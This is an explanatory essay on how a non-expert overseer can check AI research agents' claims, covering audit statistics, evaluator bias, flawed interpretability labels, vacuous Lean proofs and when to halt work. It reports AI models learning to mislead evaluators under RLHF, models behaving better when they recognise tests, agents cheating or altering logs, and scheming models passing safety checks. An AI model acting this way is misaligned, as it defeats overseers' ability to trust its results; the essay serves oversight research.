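The most serious weakness is that nobody has optimized the planted errors to pass the test. The company's 20 old failures came from people or earlier agents who had not developed their methods against it. If the test lets through 20% of those failures, it may let through 80% of the false claims from an agent that has spent weeks on similar tests.

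To measure that, the overseer has to give an agent the same chance to search when there is nothing to find, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with their data without effects. She could tell a second agent to produce a method that passes the small-model test but saves nothing at full size, and give it the same time and computing power as the first. If it succeeds easily, a pass means little. If it fails, she has some reassurance, though the first agent may be better at finding the test's weaknesses.

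She can also work backwards from her decision to the false-pass rate it requires. If she starts at 30% and wants to be 90% sure before paying for the full run, she needs a likelihood ratio of 21, which means a false-pass rate of about 4.5% or lower. To show this with reasonable confidence, she would have to run the test on about 65 false claims and see every one fail. Those claims would have to be as hard to catch as the ones the agent submits.

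## How well do non-experts judge research in practice?

The overseer will probably form an opinion of the sixty-page paper from just the abstract and main results, before anyone tests it. If the agent has no record of similar claims, she may have little else to base her prior on.

Replication projects make it possible to measure how good such opinions are, because other laboratories repeat a study and find out whether the effect appears again. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology about 27 well-known findings. Other researchers had already repeated all 27 with large samples, and 14 had held up. The participants read a short description of each study in plain language and guessed whether it would replicate. In one of the studies, for example, people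 who had just read literary fiction were better at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. (That one did not replicate.)

Participants who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second group was also shown the strength of the original evidence as a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio for a whole set of data, and was right 67% of the time. Specialists who made similar forecasts in the two replication projects were right about 65% and 72% of the time, but they judged a partly different set of studies, so the comparison is rough.

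A judgement that is right 59% of the time is weak evidence. If people were wrong equally often in both directions, a favourable opinion would multiply the odds by 0.59/0.41, or 1.44, and raise the overseer's confidence from 30% to 38%. With 67% accuracy, her confidence would rise to 47%. By comparison, a pass on her engineer's small-model test raised her confidence to 67%. The participants were also too optimistic, so their doubts deserved more weight than their approval.

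Participants' opinions were much more useful when nearly everyone agreed. Nine of the ten studies that most participants expected to replicate did so, and all four that most expected to fail did fail. Opinion was split on the other 13, of which five replicated. An overseer could therefore ask twenty colleagues about a claim and take their opinion seriously if almost all of them doubt it.

This may work less well for AI research. Most people have some experience of fiction and other people's emotions, but few have seen how the order of training texts affects a language model. Hoogeveen and colleagues expected laypeople to struggle with technical subjects such as brain scanning. They also wrote the descriptions to be clear, not to persuade.

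### Answers trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. Evaluators then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Some answers were about a long story, and others were computer programs.

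The training made the models no better at either task, but the share of their wrong answers that the evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the story questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of running.

The models were small and are long outdated, and the size of the effect is in doubt. Critics who examined the project's code argued on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that bugs had made the training unrealistic and had encouraged the models to mislead. They accepted that rewarding approval can, in general, have this effect.

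In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company thought that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards had contributed to the problem. If a company trains its research agents on whether overseers accept their papers, overseers' first impressions will probably become less reliable in the same way.

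### The materials paper that MIT disowned

Readers with far more training than the overseer can also misjudge a paper outside their field. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He described a large American company that had given 1,018 researchers, in random order, an AI tool for inventing materials. Researchers with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

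Economists had good reasons to like the paper. They trust random assignment more than any other method for measuring cause and effect, and very few studies had used it to examine AI inside a real laboratory. The data seemed to follow each invention from the first idea to a finished product. The paper also reported a striking result that bore on a current debate, which was that the best scientists gained the most from the tool and the weakest gained little. David Autor, a leading labour economist at MIT, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was "floored". Daron Acemoglu, also an economist at MIT, who had just shared a Nobel prize, praised the paper too.

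In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science approached Acemoglu and Autor, according to the *Journal*. He asked how the tool worked and why he had never heard of a laboratory that had gained so much from one. They could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which began a review. In May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers had left the university by then. MIT did not publish the review's findings, citing student privacy.

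Acemoglu and Autor could follow every statistical step in the paper, and a 44% gain is physically possible. But they did not know the industry well, and the whole setting looked odd, regardless of the statistics, to someone who knew which companies invent materials and what their AI tools could do.

Confirming the doubt should have taken much less knowledge than forming it. Somebody at MIT or at the journal considering the paper could have asked the company whether the experiment had taken place. Economists often accept confidential data from unnamed companies, which makes this question easy to skip. The overseer can have her engineer look for the training runs behind a paper even if nothing in it seems strange, so she doesn't need an expert to become suspicious first.

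### A reality check for chatbot breakthroughs

Some people with no scientific training now believe they have made a major discovery with the help of a chatbot. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, published in September 2025 by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, offers them a three-step test. It lists warning signs such as a long conversation in which the chatbot confirms the discovery, no earlier publications in the field, and words like "recursive", "quantum" and "fractal".

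The first and quickest step is to consult a leading AI model that has no memory of the project. The person decides how much weight to give the model's answer before seeing it. They then give the model a document describing the discovery and ask, among other questions, whether the work is valid, whether it is new and whether the mathematics is right. They don't reveal that the work is their own, because models tend to give more favorable answers about a user's own ideas. Eggsyntax warns readers not to take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away.

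If the idea survives, the next step is to turn it into a specific prediction with numbers, design an experiment that could prove it wrong, register the prediction and the analysis, and run the experiment. The prediction should be one that other theories don't make. Someone who can't afford the experiment should shrink the hypothesis until they can. (Eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics from this step.)

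The person should approach scientists only after that, with the shortest and simplest version of the claim they can write. They should include the raw data, the registration and the AI model's assessment, and invite readers to repeat that assessment. Even after all this, eggsyntax thinks there is a good chance that the idea is wrong or not new.

The second step drew the most substantial objection. Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong user, pointed out that plenty of good science involves no new experiment or numerical hypothesis, such as building instruments, collecting observations and finding simpler theories that make the same predictions as the old ones. Steiner would rather ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but was reluctant to add it to the post, because readers who had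 been fooled would assume their own idea was one of the exceptions.

Steiner is right about science in general, but the strict rule suits an overseer better. An overseer can see for herself whether a registered prediction came true, but she would need expertise to judge whether an agent knows the state of the art. Steiner also granted that these steps are a good way to convince people without much work on their part.

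Another commenter thought that people should engage with a model's criticisms instead of deciding in advance how much its verdict will count. Eggsyntax replied that these people had usually discussed the details at length already but lacked an overall judgement, and that without committing in advance they would find it too easy to dismiss an unwelcome answer. The commenter also complained that the test ignores whether anybody cares about the result, which eggsyntax considered too subjective to include.

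A few readers tried the first step on weak material. One submitted a deliberately crankish essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment was closest to the author's own. Another reader had a long text that he himself described as AI slop. GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several other texts, including two well-known essays, although a differently worded prompt got it classified as the work of a crank. Eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a new reviewing prompt still needs to be tested on weak material.

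Many of the rejected ideas that eggsyntax had seen would fail an even simpler check, because they added quantities with different units, such as a level of "meaningness" and the number of seconds since the Big Bang. Anyone who knows that metres can't be added to seconds can spot this. An AI research agent is unlikely to make such an obvious mistake, so the overseer's job will seldom be this easy.

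### AI judges of research proposals

The overseer may also want an AI model's opinion on which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between AI safety research proposals the way experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

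At first, the researchers barely agreed. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Using transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal, 23% to different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

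Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was still strongly confident about after the discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They compared that researcher's choices with scores from colleagues who had not taken part in the same discussion, and estimated that humans agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single colleague had scored both proposals.

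Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest among the AI models, at 60%. That is only just better than chance, because guessing on 92 pairs usually gives a score between 40% and 60%. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' mistakes are easy to detect. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. An overseer who asks a model to compare two papers should therefore ask again with the order reversed, and ignore the answer if it changes.

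The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. More time might well have helped both. Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort.

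A deeper problem with the scores is that nobody carried out the proposals. The labels record which proposal a researcher preferred, not which one would have led to better research, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could be right. The researchers also disagreed with each other so much that even the 77% figure measures how well they agree on the easier cases.

Models do much better when the results of experiments decide the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert chose experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent wrote the code for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

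The two tests measure different abilities, because a model in TasteVal works on a fixed problem and can correct itself after each experiment. Even so, the overseer will probably get more from an AI model by asking it to design a test of the sixty-page paper than by asking whether it believes the paper. Someone else should then choose which test to run. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper and each proposed five inexpensive experiments, but were worse at judging their own proposals.

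### Does judging experts take expertise?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that criteria such as Goldman's for deciding whom to believe are sound, but that novices lack the expertise to use them well.

Goldman, for example, discounts agreement among experts who aren't independent, so people who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of groupthink. But all scientists depend on one another. A biologist rightly accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. Deciding whether the scientists in a field depend on one another too much requires detailed knowledge of that field. Both sides of a dispute also usually have some financial interest in it, and an outsider can't easily tell whose judgement it has distorted.

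Levy compares the novice to an expert who makes claims outside their own field, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If people should distrust a virologist who claims to know whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs, they should also distrust a novice who settles a dispute between experts. In practice, Levy thinks, people use the criteria for judging experts to extend trust they already have. Someone who already trusts an institution, whether a university or a rival institute, will trust the experts who work there. Checking credentials more carefully won't help someone who started by trusting the wrong institution.

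Track records are the criterion closest to an outsider check, but Levy has two objections. First, an easily observed success may not settle the question. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Second, experts often disagree about what counts as success, as economists and epidemiologists did over lockdowns. Levy accepts that some track records are easy for anyone to read, but argues that disputes with such records don't last, because people use the records to settle them.

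That last argument has little force against checks on a new paper. Levy writes about long-running disputes, where people have already tried the easy tests. When an AI agent finishes a paper, there may be a decisive test that nobody has run yet. Once the engineer's two models have answered the 1,000 new exam questions, the overseer only has to see which score is higher, which takes no expertise in the field. If she registered the test in advance, the agent will have trouble arguing afterwards that the score was irrelevant.

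Judging whether a test is suitable is a serious problem for a non-expert overseer. She can see that the new method scored as well as the usual one, but not whether a small model is a reliable guide to a large one, or whether exam questions cover everything she needs the model to do. Choosing a good test can take as much expertise as following the research. Schwartz knew which standard tests would expose Claude's mistakes because he knew the physics. An overseer without that knowledge has to ask someone else to choose the test, and decide whether to trust them.

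She also has to trust her engineer to run the test properly, so Levy is right that she can't do without trust altogether. But this takes much less trust than accepting the agent's derivation, because the engineer only has to follow a written procedure, and she can pay a second engineer to repeat it.

Levy proposes improving the signals that people already rely on. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations, stock exchanges and new laws helped strangers do business safely. Levy wants similar institutions for knowledge, but admits they could give governments or companies too much power. An independent laboratory that held back test data and reran AI agents' experiments would be one such institution, and an overseer could use its results without arranging every check herself.

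## Which alignment claims lack a cheap check, and when should a failure halt the work?

The sixty-page paper claims a saving in computing power, and an exam can show whether the model that uses less is as good as the usual one. Some claims in alignment research are just as easy to test, such as the claim that a model now lies less often, but others are much harder. The hardest claim to test, that a more capable model nobody has built yet will be safe, may also be the most important.

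| Claim | Cheapest useful test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A measured failure became rarer | Run hidden test cases on the model from before and after the change | Rare failures, failures nobody looked for, and models that recognise tests |
| An internal feature represents a concept | Switch the feature off and see whether the model gets worse at that concept in particular | Whether the feature does the same job in other situations |
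| A theorem covers a training method | Replace the conclusion with an arbitrary one and see whether the proof still passes | Whether real networks meet the theorem's assumptions |
| A more capable future model will be safe | Use the same evidence and reasoning to forecast a model that already exists | Whether the next model will differ in a way that matters |

Suppose an agent reports that its training cut the rate at which a model lies under pressure from 10% to 5%. If the overseer runs 500 secret test conversations on each version, the results will usually show the drop if it is real. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations will probably not appear in either run. To show that its rate had fallen below one in 10,000, the overseer would need about 30,000 conversations without a single failure.

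The model may also behave better because it recognises the test. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being tested. After Anthropic removed the dataset, the model noticed tests less often and also behaved better. Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the recent improvement in Anthropic's models. Outsiders can't easily check this guess because it relies partly on measurements taken inside the model.

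### What a feature does

Such measurements are useful only if researchers know what a model's parts represent. To label a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, they often look at when it is active. Suppose "Monday" is the next word at one in 1,000 places in a text, but at one in 100 of the places where a certain feature is active. Because the word is ten times as common there as usual, a researcher might call this the Monday feature.

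*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a rule that accepts a feature's label if the word is more than four times as common as usual. The rule rejected all 16 fake features, such as random directions in the model's internal space. The researchers then took 600 features with very strong associations and switched each one off. If a feature contributes to predicting "Monday", switching it off should harm the model's prediction of that word more than its predictions of other words. Of the 405 features the researchers could compare with similar ones, 45% passed. When they tested equally active features with different labels on the same words, only 0.5% passed.

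The labels therefore contain real information, but an overseer who relied on them would often be wrong about what a feature does. Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the test. The researchers also ran it on directions calculated to affect the labelled word. In the smaller of their two language models, 90% of these directions passed, compared with 40% of the labelled features. In the larger model, the calculated directions failed so often that a failure there is only weak evidence against a label. When the researchers switched features on where they are normally inactive, 65% passed, so the answer also depends on what "represents" means.

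Tests that change the model need their own control. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with partly random ones, and also measured how precisely researchers could edit a model using the features from each. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

An overseer may also want to reuse a lie detector from one model on the next, which requires a mapping between the two models' internal states. A popular similarity score compares the two sets of states without using the mapping, so it stayed the same when *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ruined a mapping by rotating it at random. The paper distinguished good mappings from ruined ones by making a small change in one model, using the mapping to carry it to the other, and checking whether it had the same effect there.

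### Theorems that apply to nothing

Lean can confirm that a theorem about a training method follows from its assumptions. But if the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the theorem applies to no training method.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an error in a set of competition problems, which the set's makers have since corrected. The problem concerned an endless string of letters that repeats after N letters and no sooner. The Lean version also required that the string not repeat after zero letters, but every string matches itself when shifted by zero letters. No string could meet the conditions, so an AI model could prove the theorem without solving the problem.

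*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an easy test for this fault. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and runs the same proof again. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. The researchers added the test after they had failed to catch a theorem with contradictory assumptions. Its Lean code had looked faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language. An overseer can order this test without understanding the theorem.

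The test will miss a statement that is consistent but false. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalize part of machine learning theory in Lean, in which the AI agent missed three false statements over several rounds of review. The agent could not finish the proofs and kept proposing more drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples to the statements. If an agent has been stuck on a proof for a long time, an engineer should check whether the statement holds in a few simple cases.

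A correct theorem may still not cover the networks that companies train. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a method in which a model repeatedly trains on its own ratings of its answers, and proves that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially. The proof does not yet extend to full-scale transformers, the networks behind today's language models. An engineer could test the prediction on a transformer by running the method from a good starting model and a poor one, and measuring the gap between them after each round. If the gap doesn't shrink, at least one of the proof's assumptions fails for that network, but even if it shrinks, the network may still violate an assumption in a way that matters later.

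### Forecasting a model that doesn't exist

Nobody can test a model that hasn't been built yet, and once it has been, testing it where it could do serious harm would be dangerous. The closest substitute is for the overseer to have her agents forecast how often a recently released model will deceive people or cheat. She picks a model newer than the agents' training data and gives them evidence only from earlier models. If the forecasts are wrong, she shouldn't trust the same reasoning about the next model. Even if they are right, they only show that the reasoning worked for a model people could still examine, and it may fail for one that can hide what it is doing.

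The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, sorts fields by whether outsiders can test the experts. In an "obvious" field, the average adult can tell when the experts succeed, for example when axe-throwers hit the target or when the planes that aeronautical engineers design rarely crash. In a "subtle" field, only experts can tell good work from bad. Outsiders may still have a reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Nguyen can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and their reactors work. A subtle field with no such link is a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples.

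A field can become more obvious over time. Nguyen suggested number theory as a subtle field because he couldn't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage, but outsiders can now use the proof checker Lean to tell them apart.

Forecasting the safety of much more capable models is close to a cognitive island, a field where it takes expertise to recognize the experts. Research on today's models lets people test some related claims, but it takes an expert to judge how much those tests reveal about a future model. An overseer without that expertise can't easily tell which experts judge it well.

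Nguyen warns that people on a cognitive island can get trapped in a "runaway echo chamber". Someone with poor judgement picks advisers with poor judgement, and their advice makes the person's judgement worse, even if everybody is honest and careful. People with some expertise can do better. For example, they may notice that an adviser keeps producing arguments that, on reflection, are better than their own. This sign is less reliable when the adviser is an AI agent trained to win approval.

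### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without meaning to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which a company has each generation of agents study the safety of the next. The company deploys the next model if the evidence suggests that it is probably not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

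Some tasks in this research are "crisp", such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success. Others are "fuzzy", such as deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a large one. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people train agents by approving or rejecting their work on such tasks, the agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss.

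Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Many physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. But if a safety assessment is wrong, a company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

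Correct papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model is scheming. A safe model would pass the test in every paper, and a scheming model would pass each one a third of the time. If the tests were independent, ten passes would reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 59,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming model would then pass all ten. Ten passes would then reduce the chance of scheming only to about one in 11, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would still leave it at about one in 11.

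A flawed measure of alignment can spread in a similar way. If one agent invents it and others use it to choose their methods, the flaw affects all of their results.

### The case for optimism

Leike is more hopeful. He argues that human researchers only have to build an AI researcher that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He says they should be able to understand its work because alignment is their own field. He also points out that much of the work can already be scored. For example, automated audits measure how badly a model behaves, and Anthropic made fairly simple changes to training that cut one kind of harmful behaviour by AI agents to almost zero in its tests.

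But he concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He suggests that agents could make up for poor judgement about what to study by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting results. A commenter on the essay replied that people can't check judgement as a separate step, because even an agent writing routine code has to decide what to plot and which patterns to report. If all the agents run on similar models, they may all make the same mistakes.

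Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a number, and some resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have judged fairly well. The rest is conceptual, such as working out how a future AI system might go wrong. People can think and argue about it, but no experiment shows who was right, and disagreements often last. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to test ways of judging the conceptual work. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, because they need it to automate other valuable research.

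*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes treating alignment as a problem of generalisation. Developers train a model on an imperfect measure of what they want, then need to know whether it will do what they want in new situations. A program trained to detect cows using pictures taken in grassy fields, for instance, may not recognise a cow on sand. Researchers can study many such failures with held-out tests. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people can't judge a task reliably, they can't directly measure whether good performance has carried over to it.

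The optimists have a good case when problems can be measured. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten such problems, and the agents' methods held up on new tests. But somebody still has to combine such results into a judgement about the next model, and Carlsmith accepts that this work is partly conceptual. AI models don't seem ready to do it, since even the best model in TASTE was only slightly better than chance at choosing between research proposals. For now, an overseer can let agents do much of the measurable work, but experts should review the assumptions that connect it to a deployment decision.

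### Sixty audits and 10,000 claims

Suppose the overseer now runs an alignment programme whose agents produce 10,000 claims a month. She picks 60 at random, her engineers check them thoroughly, and all 60 hold up. If 5% of the claims were false, the chance of picking 60 true ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. (A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of audits, as long as none has failed.)

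After 60 audits without a failure, nearly 500 of the 10,000 claims could still be false. To bring that number down to 50, she would need about 600 such audits. Both figures hold only if the engineers catch every false claim they examine. If they miss 20% of them, about 600 claims could be false after the first 60 audits, rather than 500.

A random sample can miss the claims that matter most. If the decision to deploy a model depends on 20 of the 10,000 claims, a random sample of 60 has only an 11% chance of including any of them. She should have her engineers check all 20. To find them, she needs a record of which results depend on which, such as the graphs of claims and evidence that Ma proposes. An agent can draw a misleading graph too, but a reviewer can check it one link at a time.

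She could also run an automatic check on every claim. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 claims are false, and the check catches 80% of false claims but wrongly flags 2% of true ones. It will flag 80 false claims and 198 true ones. If a reviewer needs a day to resolve each flag, one month's flags will keep 13 people busy full-time, and seven in ten will be false alarms. Reviewers may soon start dismissing flags without examining them properly. Running a second, independent check with the same error rates on the flagged claims would cut the 198 false alarms to about four, but it would wrongly clear 16 of the 80 false claims.

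The overseer can't halt the programme every time a check fails, either. If her engineers' audits also had a false-alarm rate of 2%, 60 audits would produce at least one failure 70% of the time even if every claim were true. She should have someone confirm a failure before she acts on it.

### One mistake or many

Once the overseer's engineers have confirmed a failure, she needs to find out whether other claims have the same fault. If an agent copied one number from the wrong run, the damage may be limited to one paper. But a fault in a scoring program, like the one that gave Sakana its false speedups, can affect every result the program scored.

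Several failures with something in common suggest a shared cause. Suppose ten scoring programs each handle a tenth of the claims, and three audits fail. If the failures were unrelated, all three would involve the same program about 1% of the time. If all three do involve the same program, the engineers should inspect it and audit more of the claims it scored.

Chen and colleagues excluded only the 39 runs in which they had detected cheating. That was reasonable, mainly because they also tested the winning methods on data the agents had never seen. The cheating monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could have missed the same trick in many runs.

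### When to stop

For an isolated mistake, a correction is enough. The agent fixes the claim and repeats any work that used it, and the programme continues.

If the overseer suspects a common cause, she should pause the work that depends on it until her engineers know how far the problem extends. Other projects can carry on. She should also postpone anything she can't undo, such as releasing a model whose safety assessment uses the suspect results.

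If the engineers confirm the common cause, she should withdraw every result that depends on it until somebody has redone that result. Suppose a faulty program scored 800 claims and another 1,500 build on those. She would withdraw all 2,300, even though many may turn out to be true, and keep the other 7,700. If the agents saved their trained models, an engineer may only have to score the models again.

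She should stop the whole programme if the failure undermines her reasons for trusting the rest of it, as it would if the agents had altered their logs or obtained the hidden test data. She should also set a limit in advance on how many of the decisive claims can fail before she stops, because after months of work she may be tempted to treat every failure as an isolated one.

Stopping sound work also has a cost. Suppose that a week's pause costs $1 million and would reveal any shared fault, and that continuing with one would waste a $50 million training run. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a shared fault is above 2%. Releasing a dangerous model could do far more than $50 million of damage, so a much smaller chance would justify delaying a release.

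Pausing safety research can also be dangerous. Carlsmith worries that AI will greatly speed up work on more capable models while safety work has to wait for slow human researchers. If the overseer stops the safety research while the rest of the company keeps building the next model, that model may have fewer safeguards. When a failure casts doubt on the next model's safety, the company should hold back that model first and let the unaffected safety research continue.
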